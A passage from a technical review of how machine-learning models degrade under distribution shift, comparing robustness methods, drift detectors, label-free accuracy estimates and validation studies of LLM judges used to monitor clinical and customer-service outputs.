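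| Sentiment of product reviews | New users, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

All scores are accuracies except those for the animal photos, which account for both missed animals and false identifications and give each species equal weight. For comments and reviews, the "no shift" figure is the average over everybody.

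The specialised methods clearly beat plain training only on the comments, the one dataset of the ten in which the shift was purely a change in group proportions, which group DRO is designed to handle. Even there, group DRO's 70.0% was far below the overall average. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM on the same data to their own implementation, which sampled the minority groups more often. On the tumour slides, repeated runs of the same method varied so much (a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points) that the ranking of the methods means little.

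A model can also score lower in a new environment because the cases there are harder. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues checked this by training a second model on a mixture that included the new environment and testing it on the same new cases. For the satellite images, the second model scored 48.6% in the worst region, so those cases could be learned, and the first model's fall to 32.3% was mainly due to the distribution shift. For records of New York police stops, performance differed widely between racial groups and places, but training specifically on the worst-served ones did not reduce the differences, so a distribution shift could not have caused them.

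Every deployed model has to work on data newer than its training data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) split five datasets by date to make six tasks and compared 13 methods on them. A model trained in the ordinary way to tell the sex of American pupils from yearbook photos taken before 1970 was 98.0% accurate on photos from that period and 79.5% accurate on later ones. The AUROC of a model that predicted death in hospital fell from 0.909 to 0.729 on later data. Across the six tasks, the scores of models trained this way fell by an average of 11.5 points, counting AUROC as a percentage. The paper's abstract gives a larger average drop of 20%.

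Yao and colleagues treated overlapping windows of time as environments so that they could test methods that need them. None of the methods was consistently better than plain training, but results on individual tasks varied a lot. In classifying research papers by title, a model trained on one period after another reached 50.3%, compared with 45.9% for plain training and 39.1% for group DRO. In predicting hospital deaths, the same step-by-step training gave an AUROC of 0.634, well below plain training. CORAL did best on that task with 0.780, but its lead of 0.05 over plain training could be luck, because the standard deviation between runs of plain training was 0.09.

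### Data augmentation

In *data augmentation*, developers alter training examples in ways that leave the correct answer unchanged. DomainBed, for example, cropped and mirrored images at random, shifted their colours and turned one in ten grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features. If colour varies at random while the label stays the same, a network learns not to rely on colour. This helps when colour changes after release, but does harm when the answer depends on colour, as it does on the flu clinic's test strips. A variant called *mixup* blends two examples and their labels, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. Mixup averaged 67.1% on DomainBed, about the same as plain training.

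Researchers often test models on artificial changes too, because these are easy to produce. Taori and colleagues examined whether robustness to 38 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur and simulated fog, predicts robustness to natural shifts. Effective robustness to the corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to the natural shift in ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other.

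Augmentation has helped in some cases where the artificial change resembles the real one. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images improved performance on naturally blurred photographs. Taori and colleagues found that a combination of two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a test set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of everyday objects. A good score on artificial corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well in a new hospital or a new year, and a team should test an augmentation on the kind of shift it expects.

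### Large pretrained models and weight averaging

Many developers now start from a large model that someone else has trained on broad data. One example is CLIP, which learned from images and their captions and can classify pictures into categories named only in words. Developers can use such a model as it is (*zero-shot*) or train it further on examples of their own task (*fine-tune* it). Fine-tuning raises accuracy on data like those examples but often makes the model less robust.

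*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced a simple way to keep some of both advantages, known as *WiSE-FT*. Developers fine-tune the model, keep a copy of the original, and average the two, parameter by parameter:

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁,

where θ₀ is the original and θ₁ the fine-tuned model. With α = 0.5, a parameter that was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after it becomes 0.4. The average of two unrelated networks would normally be useless. It works here because fine-tuning starts from the original, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of parameters. In the paper's experiments, averaging improved accuracy under shift compared with ordinary fine-tuning and kept it high on the original kind of data. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run. Developers without labels from the new conditions can't find the best α, but *Benchmarking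 Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) follows the original work in using 0.5 as the default.

Researchers have since applied weight averaging to language models for a different purpose. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that averaged models gave more varied answers, which raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at a competition mathematics problem was correct. This shows that weight averaging is feasible in language models, but the study did not test it under distribution shift.

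Large pretrained models have also made some of the older benchmarks too easy. On PACS, plain training reached 85.7% in 2020, while *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average of 98.6% for one of its configurations. Its method gives the classifier a description of the environment, such as "a pencil sketch", instead of trying to remove the differences between environments. This usually beat plain training on the same features, but the gain was marginal or absent for the largest models, so most of the progress on PACS since 2020 seems to come from pretraining. It is less clear how much of that progress is better robustness. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that the pretraining data may have included the test images or very similar ones, so the test environment may not have been new to the model. The paper instead fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests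 it on a broader range of domains, some with different categories.

Reruns of the older experiments on networks of the same size have mostly supported DomainBed's conclusion. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran IB-ERM, a method that penalises features carrying more information than the task needs. On animal photos from new camera locations, IB-ERM reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for plain training and the 56.4% its inventors had reported. On pictures of office and household objects, it was 1.5 points worse than plain training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still treats the strength of well-tuned plain training as the field's pivotal finding, and examines the same question for models that combine several kinds of input.

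### Adapting during use

All the methods so far fix the model before release. In *test-time adaptation*, the model keeps changing while it is in use, without any labels. A common version minimises the *entropy* of the predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

entropy = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over the possible answers y.

A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Tent, the best-known method of this kind, works as follows:

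1. Collect a batch of live inputs and compute the model's predictions.
2. Calculate the average entropy of those predictions.
3. Adjust the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal features, so that the entropy falls.
4. Repeat with the next batch, starting from the adjusted model.

The idea is that confident predictions are more often right, so making the model more confident on new data may also make it more accurate. But entropy does not depend on the correct answers, so a model that answers "cat" to everything with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, even when it is wrong.

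*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) covers more than 400 papers on adaptation and sorts the methods by what they adjust: the model, the inference, the normalisation, the input or the prompt.

A strong label shift can make a method like Tent harmful because the model's normalisation layers subtract the current batch's average from each feature. If nearly every picture in the batch shows a cat, that average contains whatever is typical of cats, and subtracting it removes the evidence that the classifier needs.

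Settings for test-time adaptation are also hard to choose, because each batch changes the model that processes the next one and there are no labels to check whether the change helped. Published results were hard to compare because researchers had tested their methods under different conditions, so *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced a common benchmark with ten algorithms.

*REALM* (2023) shows that noisy, unrepresentative samples can also make entropy minimisation fail, and describes earlier methods that skip such samples. Adaptation also takes time. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* supplied data at a constant speed, so slow methods fell behind. In this test, SHOT, a method from 2020, beat SAR, the leading method of 2023.

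Adaptation also makes monitoring harder, because the model that made a prediction may have changed by the time the label arrives. A team that uses adaptation therefore needs to keep the original model for comparison and rollback.

### Declining to answer

With *abstention*, a model gives no answer on cases that appear unlike those it was built for, and a person or another system handles them instead. *Conformal prediction* offers a principled way, based on ranking cases, to set how different a case must be before the model abstains. WATCH, the monitoring method in the previous section, uses the same ranking idea to raise alarms.

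Suppose developers have 99 held-out cases with known answers for a classifier. For each case, they compute a score, 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer, and sort the scores from low to high. They want the classifier's list of possible answers to include the correct one 90% of the time, so they use the 90th score as the limit. If that score is 0.7, the classifier lists every answer with a probability of at least 30%. For an image with probabilities of 90% cat and 10% dog, the list contains only "cat", and the system answers. The system abstains if the probabilities are 55% cat and 45% dog, because the list has two entries, or if four answers have 25% each, because the list is empty.

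The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. The list contains the correct answer if the score falls in the first 90 places, and the chance of that is at least 90%.

This guarantee applies to the lists, and the answers the system actually gives can be less accurate. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 cases have two-entry lists, all of which include the correct answer. If the lists are right in 900 cases overall, then only 500 of the 600 answers the system gives are correct, or 83%. A fair test of abstention should report both the accuracy on answered cases and the share of cases answered, since almost any classifier can look accurate by answering only the easiest ones.

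The guarantee also fails when the distribution shifts, because the new case is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Developers can add a second check that ranks each input by how unusual it is. If the system abstains whenever fewer than 5% of the held-out cases were at least as unusual, it will refuse about 5% of cases in normal conditions and more under many covariate shifts. COMPOSER, a hospital system for predicting sepsis, abstains on unfamiliar cases in live use. This check can miss concept drift entirely. When the cold virus starts colouring the clinic's test strips, a coloured strip looks as familiar as before, so the system keeps answering.

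### From a benchmark to a live service

A benchmark is fixed, with every input present and every label known, but in a live service blood results can arrive late and units can change. The service's predictions also influence what people do, which changes later data. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a few of the possible shifts, so a model that handled all of those shifts could still fail on another. They suggest that evaluation on fixed datasets may not be enough and that safety requires careful analysis in the field where a model is used.

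WILDS and Wild-Time answer part of this objection. Their shifts are real differences between hospitals, cameras and years, and nobody designed them to suit a method. Wild-Time tests models on a single split by date and also has a version in which researchers update the model at each point in time and test it on the next few periods, much as a company that retrains regularly would. Most of the findings were the same in both versions. This makes it unlikely that specialised methods fail to beat plain training only because the test data is artificial.

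However, the benchmarks can't show how often a live model will degrade, because their makers chose datasets on which models degrade. Koh and colleagues left out datasets whose shifts caused little harm, including several based on Amazon and Yelp reviews where performance fell only modestly over time. Yao and colleagues required performance to fall substantially and gradually, so sudden changes are missing. To protect patients' privacy, their hospital data gives dates only in three-year blocks, so nobody can tell whether a model got worse within a month or over two years.

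In WILDS, the methods also had an advantage that they would not always have in deployment. Developers could tune every method on labelled data from an environment that was in neither the training set nor the test set. A hospital group with several sites could do the same by holding one site back, but an organisation with a single site and no later data would have to choose its settings without such data.

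## Controlled experiments on drift detectors and accuracy estimates

Before labels arrive, the owner of a deployed model needs some sign of whether its performance has dropped. A *drift detector* raises an alarm when live data differs from the data of a reference period. A *label-free accuracy estimate* is a figure for live accuracy calculated from the model's inputs and outputs alone. The impossibility argument shows that no tool can work for every kind of shift, so researchers test which shifts each tool can handle. They run the tool on shifted data without the labels, then use the labels to check the result.

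### Comparing new data with old

The simplest detectors test one feature at a time. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients were under 50 last year and 45% are under 50 this month. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* compares the two shares at every age cutoff and takes the largest difference, here 15 percentage points. With 100 patients in each group, chance alone produces a difference of more than 19 points about 5% of the time, so 19 points is the threshold for a test at the 5% level, and the test raises no alarm. With 1,000 patients in each group, the threshold is about 6 points, and the same difference raises an alarm.

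A team that tests 20 features usually divides the 5% significance threshold by 20 to keep false alarms rare, which makes each test less sensitive. Testing features separately also misses changes in how they relate to each other. If a hospital's older patients used to be mostly men and are now mostly women, the distributions of age and sex may each look the same as before.

In images, the single features are pixels, which mean little on their own. Detectors therefore often compress each image into a short list of numbers. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which the images vary most, and an *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to shrink an image and rebuild it. The analyst can test each number separately or the whole list at once. One common test of the whole list, *maximum mean discrepancy*, scores how similar pairs of cases are and computes

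average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases.

The result is near zero if both groups come from the same distribution. To see how large it could be by chance, the analyst shuffles the cases between the two groups many times and recomputes it after each shuffle.

A deployed classifier already compresses its inputs, because it turns each image into a probability for every possible answer. Testing these probabilities for drift takes almost no extra computation. One can also train a separate classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than chance on cases it was not trained on, the data has changed.

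Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these detectors on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. To create shifts, they added noise, rotated and moved the images, removed examples of one class, or altered images to fool the classifier. All tests ran at the 5% significance level. The table gives the share of shifts that four of the detectors found, by number of new images.

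| What the detector tests | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Images compressed by PCA | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| The model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| A classifier that separates old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the output probabilities worked best, but even with 10,000 images it missed about a fifth of the shifts, most of them small. With 100 images, this detector found 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. At that sample size, it found 64% of the shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten, as might happen when one scanner in a department malfunctions.

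Harmless changes set off some of the alarms. In one test, the old photographs showed 100 objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The detector found the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues also got an alarm when they compared the official training and test images of digits, a split that researchers had treated as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they labelled the images that the old-versus-new classifier was most certain were new and measured the model's accuracy on those. This still required labels, though 100 to 1,000 times fewer than there were images.

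### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's *confidence* is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If confidence is well calibrated, its average equals the accuracy, so the simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the confidence on the new cases. The thresholded estimate of Garg and colleagues also uses these confidences, but in a different way.

Suppose a model got eight of ten held-out cases right, with confidences of 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 and 55%. Eight of these confidences are above 65%, so a threshold of 65% matches the model's accuracy of 80%. Ten new unlabeled cases have confidences of 98, 94, 90, 82, 75, 68, 62, 58, 55 and 52%. Their average confidence is 73%, but only six are above the threshold, so the thresholded accuracy estimate is 60%.

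The eight old cases above the threshold can include wrong answers, provided that an equal number of answers below it are right. The estimate stays accurate on new data as long as these two numbers remain equal. They stop being equal when a shift makes the model confidently wrong. For example, if the model gave every new case a confidence of 95%, the estimate would be 100% however many answers were wrong.

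Garg and colleagues calibrated the confidences on old labelled data, then tested the method on images and text. They compared it with average confidence and with a method that trains two copies of a model from different random starts and estimates the error rate as the share of cases on which the copies disagree. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

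| Data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews (WILDS) | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, subtypes seen in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

The threshold gave the smallest error in every row, and for the first three datasets it was accurate enough to reveal a fall in accuracy of 5 or 10 points. It was much less accurate when the classes contained subtypes that were absent from the model's training data, such as unfamiliar breeds of dog. An estimate that is typically 14.5 points off could entirely miss a fall as large as the average in the Wild-Time experiments.

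Overall accuracy can also hide a failure on one class. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) therefore estimates sensitivity (the share of true cases that the model finds) and precision (the share of its positive answers that are right). In one test with artificial shifts, a single confidence threshold gave an average error of 17.1 points, and a separate threshold for each class reduced it to 8.5. Even the smaller error is too large to detect a modest fall in performance.

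These estimates all depend on the outputs of the model being checked. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that a shift amplifies the model's biases and so distorts the estimate too. Their method blends the deployed model's predictions with those of a large pretrained model, then measures how closely the deployed model agrees with the blend. They report consistent improvements over earlier methods. The approach helps only where the pretrained model doesn't make the same mistakes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested performance estimates under strong assumptions about the source of the change, although a changed population and faulty data can occur together.

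### Disagreement as a warning

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, also use disagreement, but they train classifiers specifically to disagree. Their test, the Detectron, is for covariate shift and works as follows:

1. Take the deployed model, its labelled training data and a small batch of new cases without labels.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to fit the training data and, as far as that allows, to contradict the deployed model on the new cases.
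3. Set aside the cases on which it succeeded and train another classifier on the rest, up to a total of five.
4. Record the share of new cases on which at least one of them disagreed with the deployed model.
5. Run the same procedure on 100 equally small batches of unseen old cases, and raise the alarm if the share for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of those results.

The classifier is rewarded for getting training cases right and for contradicting the deployed model on a batch of n new cases. If the training data determines the answer to a new case, the classifier can't contradict the model there without getting training cases wrong. Each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1), so that getting a training case wrong in order to disagree always lowers the total reward. In a batch of 50, for example, contradicting the model on every case adds 50/51, slightly less than the reward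 for a single correct training case. Widespread disagreement therefore means that the training data doesn't determine the answers to the new cases.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets, with 100 random batches for each batch size and false alarms fixed at 5%. On tissue slides from a different hospital, it detected the shift in 97% of batches of just 10 cases, compared with 42% for the best competing method and 16% for a test of output probabilities. On a newly collected version of the small photographs, it detected the shift in 37% of batches of 10 and 83% of batches of 50. A variant that measures how uncertain the group of classifiers is did better on records of heart patients, detecting 45% of batches of 10 and 100% of batches of 50. However, a plain old-versus-new classifier already detected 98% of the batches of 50 patients. The method's advantage is greatest when there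 are few cases, which is why *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses it for samples under 100.

These results don't yet show that the test can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. All three shifts in the main experiments lowered accuracy, and the 5% false-alarm rate applies to batches with no shift.

### When the data changes and performance does not

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test of drift detection. The researchers had 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020, and a model for detecting 14 findings. Their drift detector combined compressed images with the model's outputs and compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one. It raised an alarm over the first wave of the pandemic after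 a delay, but the model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

This shows that a real and medically obvious change can leave an average performance measure almost unchanged, but it doesn't show that the model was safe to use during the pandemic. The AUROC covered 14 findings, and COVID-19 was not one of them. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, which may itself become less accurate when the reports change. Averaging can also hide larger changes in the scores for individual findings, as it did when Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites and the averaged scores changed by less than 3%.

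In the same study, detection depended heavily on the number of cases and the kind of change. With 4,000 images in each group, a 5% increase in patients aged 18–35 was enough, but increases had to reach 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men before the detector found them. With 500 images, it missed even the largest increase in men, 50%. The hospital group's dataset contains about 130 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 would take about a month, and a small hospital would need much longer.

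*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separated shift from harm more directly. The last layer of its chest X-ray models computes each output as a weighted sum of 1,024 internal features, so some changes to the features leave the output the same. If an output is 2a − b, for example, raising a by 1 and b by 2 does not change it. The researchers created six versions of a shift that moved the features but left all the model's outputs unchanged. A detector that tested the compressed features raised an alarm all six times, while a detector that tested the outputs raised none.

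They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness, and ran each detector on 200 old and 200 new images. Judged by detection rate alone, the feature detector did much better. With two models, it raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, compared with 52% for the output detector. On unaltered images, each raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests.

The ranking of these signals changed when Badea and colleagues used them to predict how much performance would fall. They measured harm by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and made predictions for kinds of alteration they had left out of the fitting. Guessing the average harm gave an error of 0.0148. Using the change in the model's average output probabilities reduced the error to 0.0068, while the feature signals did no better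 than the guess. But for falls in AUROC, the output signal's error was 63% larger than the guess's, and the best feature signal's was 43% smaller. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so a signal that predicts poor calibration may be a poor predictor of changes in AUROC.

Both models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers used the models anyway and disclosed this. Two further models with AUROCs of about 0.77 produced the same contrast. Feature alarms occurred in 57 of 60 tests and output alarms in 36, with no output alarms when only irrelevant features had shifted.

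### Four combinations and what the errors cost

A drift detector can therefore be right about the data and wrong about performance. The possible combinations are as follows.

| Monitored data | Performance | Example | Cost if the detector misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Worse | Tissue slides arrive from a new hospital | With no alarm, users get worse predictions until labels arrive |
| Changed | Same | A camera photographs the same objects from the other side | Staff investigate, and may retrain a model that was working |
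| Unchanged | Worse | Flu becomes rarer while a cold virus colours the clinic's test strips | With no alarm, users get worse predictions and false reassurance |
| Unchanged | Same | An ordinary month | A chance alarm wastes time and makes staff less likely to act on the next one |

The flu example is a case of concept drift. The clinic's model still flags as many patients as it did in October, but only about half as many of them have flu, and no detector that tests inputs or outputs could catch this.

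The share of drift alarms that reflect a fall in performance depends on how common harmless shifts are. Suppose that in 100 weeks of monitoring, 5 bring a harmful shift, 40 a harmless one and 55 none. A detector that finds 90% of all shifts and has a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise about 43 alarms, of which 4 or 5 would reflect a fall in performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticizes tests on single features because they do not take performance into account and can lead to unnecessary retraining.

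An alarm about a shift that seems harmless can still be useful. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model each month on a labelled sample with a fixed mix of patients. Suppose the model is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women, and the sample contains 90 men and 10 women. The measured error is 6.5%. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the true error rises to 18.5%, but the sample still gives 6.5%. With a drift alarm, the hospital would know to change its sample. Where labels are expensive, teams can also use alarms to decide when to pay for them.

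### Detectors aimed at harm

One way to reduce needless alarms is to test only for shifts that could harm the model's performance. If the detector in the 100-week example caught 80% of harmful shifts but flagged only 10% of harmless ones, it would raise about 11 alarms, 4 of them justified, and spare the staff about 32 investigations.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes such a detector, called D3M. It argues that earlier methods, including those based on disagreement, had no guarantee against alarms on harmless shifts, and it provides such a guarantee for D3M. In its experiments, D3M raised few alarms when performance had not fallen and was competitive with standard methods at detecting real drops. D3M also does not need the training data during monitoring, which matters where privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping that data.

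Detectors of this type need assumptions that drift detectors don't. The Detectron assumes covariate shift and can miss concept drift, such as the effect of the cold virus at the flu clinic. The test also loses its power if classifiers of the chosen type can fit the training data in many different ways, because they can then contradict the deployed model on old and new cases alike. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

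Even when these assumptions hold, disagreement shows only that other answers would fit the training data equally well, and the deployed model's answers may still be right. Badea and colleagues also found that the signal that best predicted a worse Brier score was one of the wrong ones to use for AUROC, so anyone building a detector for harm has to specify which measure of performance it should track.

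### A monitoring service on stored X-rays

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these tools. The service is *federated*, meaning patient data stays in each hospital and only summary results leave it. The researchers, some of whom work for the platform's maker, Newton's Tree, ran it with two commercial AI products on stored chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts, 898 at one and 564 at the other. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

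To check the inputs, the service compressed each image and measured its distance from the average image. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first site. The researchers report that 90% of these had quality problems such as poor positioning, although their breakdown by cause covers only 66 images. The number flagged means little in itself, because they set the threshold just above the 90th percentile of the distances in the same collection. Set this way, it would flag slightly under 10% of almost any collection. The method picks out unusual images but doesn't show that the images have changed over time.

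The service monitored the outputs with CUSUM charts, adjusted for age and sex, that were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report each finding. Most findings were stable, with three alarms for one product and one for the other. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts, so on average about one chart in 20 would raise a false alarm by chance. They also had no correct answers to compare with the outputs, so they could not tell whether any alarm reflected a rise in errors.

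The service also recorded how often human readers accepted the AI's results. At the second site, acceptance rose from about 70% to just over 80% over ten sessions, according to the fitted model. The readers may have come to rely on the AI too much, or they may have learned when to trust it. Luis and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no correct answers to compare the results against. The platform also deleted that site's input and output data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it. The study shows that such a service can run inside hospitals, but provides no detection rate or false-alarm rate for real falls in performance.

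### Why simulated shifts may flatter a detector

Researchers who inject a shift usually introduce it all at once and often apply it to every case. A real change may start at one clinic and spread, which is closer to the condition with one altered image in ten, where detection was much worse. Researchers also choose the shift, and may choose one their detector is suited to finding. When Badea and colleagues moved the internal features in a direction that their compression had discarded, the feature detector raised no alarm in any of six tests.

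Experiments can also understate false-alarm rates. Most draw old and new cases at random from a fixed collection, so without a shift the two groups differ only by chance. In a hospital, cases vary with weekends, holidays and winter infections, and this month always differs somewhat from last month. A detector with 5% false alarms in the laboratory could therefore raise many more in use, in response to real but harmless differences. Rabanser and colleagues left streaming data, where neighbouring cases resemble each other, as an open problem.

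Artificial shifts can be harder than natural ones, however. For the small photographs, the thresholded estimate of Garg and colleagues was 4.3 points off on artificial corruptions and 3.0 on natural shifts. Its largest errors came from classes with unfamiliar subtypes, a shift that researchers had also constructed. It matters more whether the test includes the kinds of change that a particular system will meet. A hospital with a few years of labelled records can test a detector on the changes it has already met by running the detector over those records in their original order and counting how many alarms coincided with a fall in performance.

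## Validation studies of AI models that monitor other models

A drift detector can show that this month's discharge summaries look different from last month's, but not whether one of them leaves out a drug. An LLM judge can try to catch such omissions, and it can grade thousands of texts a day. Its verdicts are then used in place of labels, so their value depends on how often they are wrong. Few monitoring tools come with measured error rates. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from vendors and other non-academic sources.

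### From live traffic to an alarm

A monitoring pipeline built around an LLM judge usually works as follows:

1. Software draws a random sample of live conversations or documents.
2. The judge receives each one with a written rubric and any reference material, and returns a verdict with a reason.
3. The team tracks the share of flagged outputs from week to week, for instance with a CUSUM chart.
4. People review the cases on which the judge is unsure or a mistake would be serious.

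The verdict can be a score on a scale, a preference between two texts, or a pass or fail. Pass or fail suits monitoring best because it gives a failure rate directly. The accuracy of such a judge has two measures, its sensitivity (here the share of faulty outputs that it flags) and its *specificity* (the share of good outputs that it passes). To measure them, researchers need a human reference standard, in which experts grade the same outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The reviews in step 4 can't provide one because they leave out the mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence.

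### Judges compared with clinicians

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on real conversations at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. In these 1,285 exchanges, an AI assistant answered 112 patients' questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians graded each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt on 132 simulated questions and did not change it afterwards.

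| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians: correct (928) | 878 | 50 |
| Physicians: incorrect (357) | 35 | 322 |

"Incorrect" here includes incomplete answers, missing answers and needless advice to seek emergency care. The judge's sensitivity to faulty answers was 322/357, or 90.2%, and its specificity was 878/928, or 94.6%. (The paper treats correct answers as the positive cases, so it uses the two names the other way round.)

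Judge and physicians agreed on 93.4% of the exchanges, but two graders who guessed would also agree on some. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The physicians marked 72% of the answers correct and the judge marked 71% correct. Two graders assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 59.4% of the time, but the physicians and the judge agreed 93.4% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.934 − 0.594)/(1 − 0.594), or 0.84, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

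The assistant's overall error rate was also similar whether measured by the judge (28.9%) or by physicians (27.8%), partly because the judge's 50 false flags and 35 misses nearly cancelled out, but they would not do so at every error rate. If only 5% of the assistant's answers were faulty, the same judge would flag 9.6%, and more than half of the flagged answers would be good. The published confidence intervals are probably also a little too narrow, because they treat the exchanges as independent although each patient contributed about 11 on average.

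Judges have also done well at evaluating clinical summaries. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford and colleagues, 2025) used 160 summaries of patients' records for development and 40 for testing. According to the review *Artificial Authority*, the study's best-known judge reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

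*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that LLM judges' agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. Like accuracy, agreement can be misleading when faults are rare, because a judge that passed everything would score well. Agreement can also vary by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

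*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable of these results. The study tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, as judges of four sets of German clinical texts that experts had already graded. In the task closest to monitoring, the judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. They caught between 13% and 90% of clinically harmful errors, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that caught 90% raised so many false alarms that it had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts. With the same kind of prompt, a version of that model designed to reason at length before answering caught 62%.

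Scores on a scale were even less reliable. When Pakull and colleagues replaced the expert panel with a judge that agreed relatively well with the experts, it chose a different category from them on 57% of the individual ratings. It rated accuracy too high on most of the hospital reports, which is a serious fault in a monitor because a team tracking its average accuracy score would start from an inflated baseline. The score could still reveal a decline, but only if the judge kept overrating accuracy by the same amount.

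### A judge in customer service

A judge can also detect faults without anyone learning of them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) of the company Lumivate studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurant and café brands. A program generated the test conversations, each with five to nine customer messages. In one batch of 100, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automated pass/fail check flagged none.

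The explanation lay mostly in the software around the judge. The check reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and ignored the judge's scores. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes caused a conversation to fail. Of the 125 notes, 114 concerned the contents of the cart or the order confirmation step. The rubric offered only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice.

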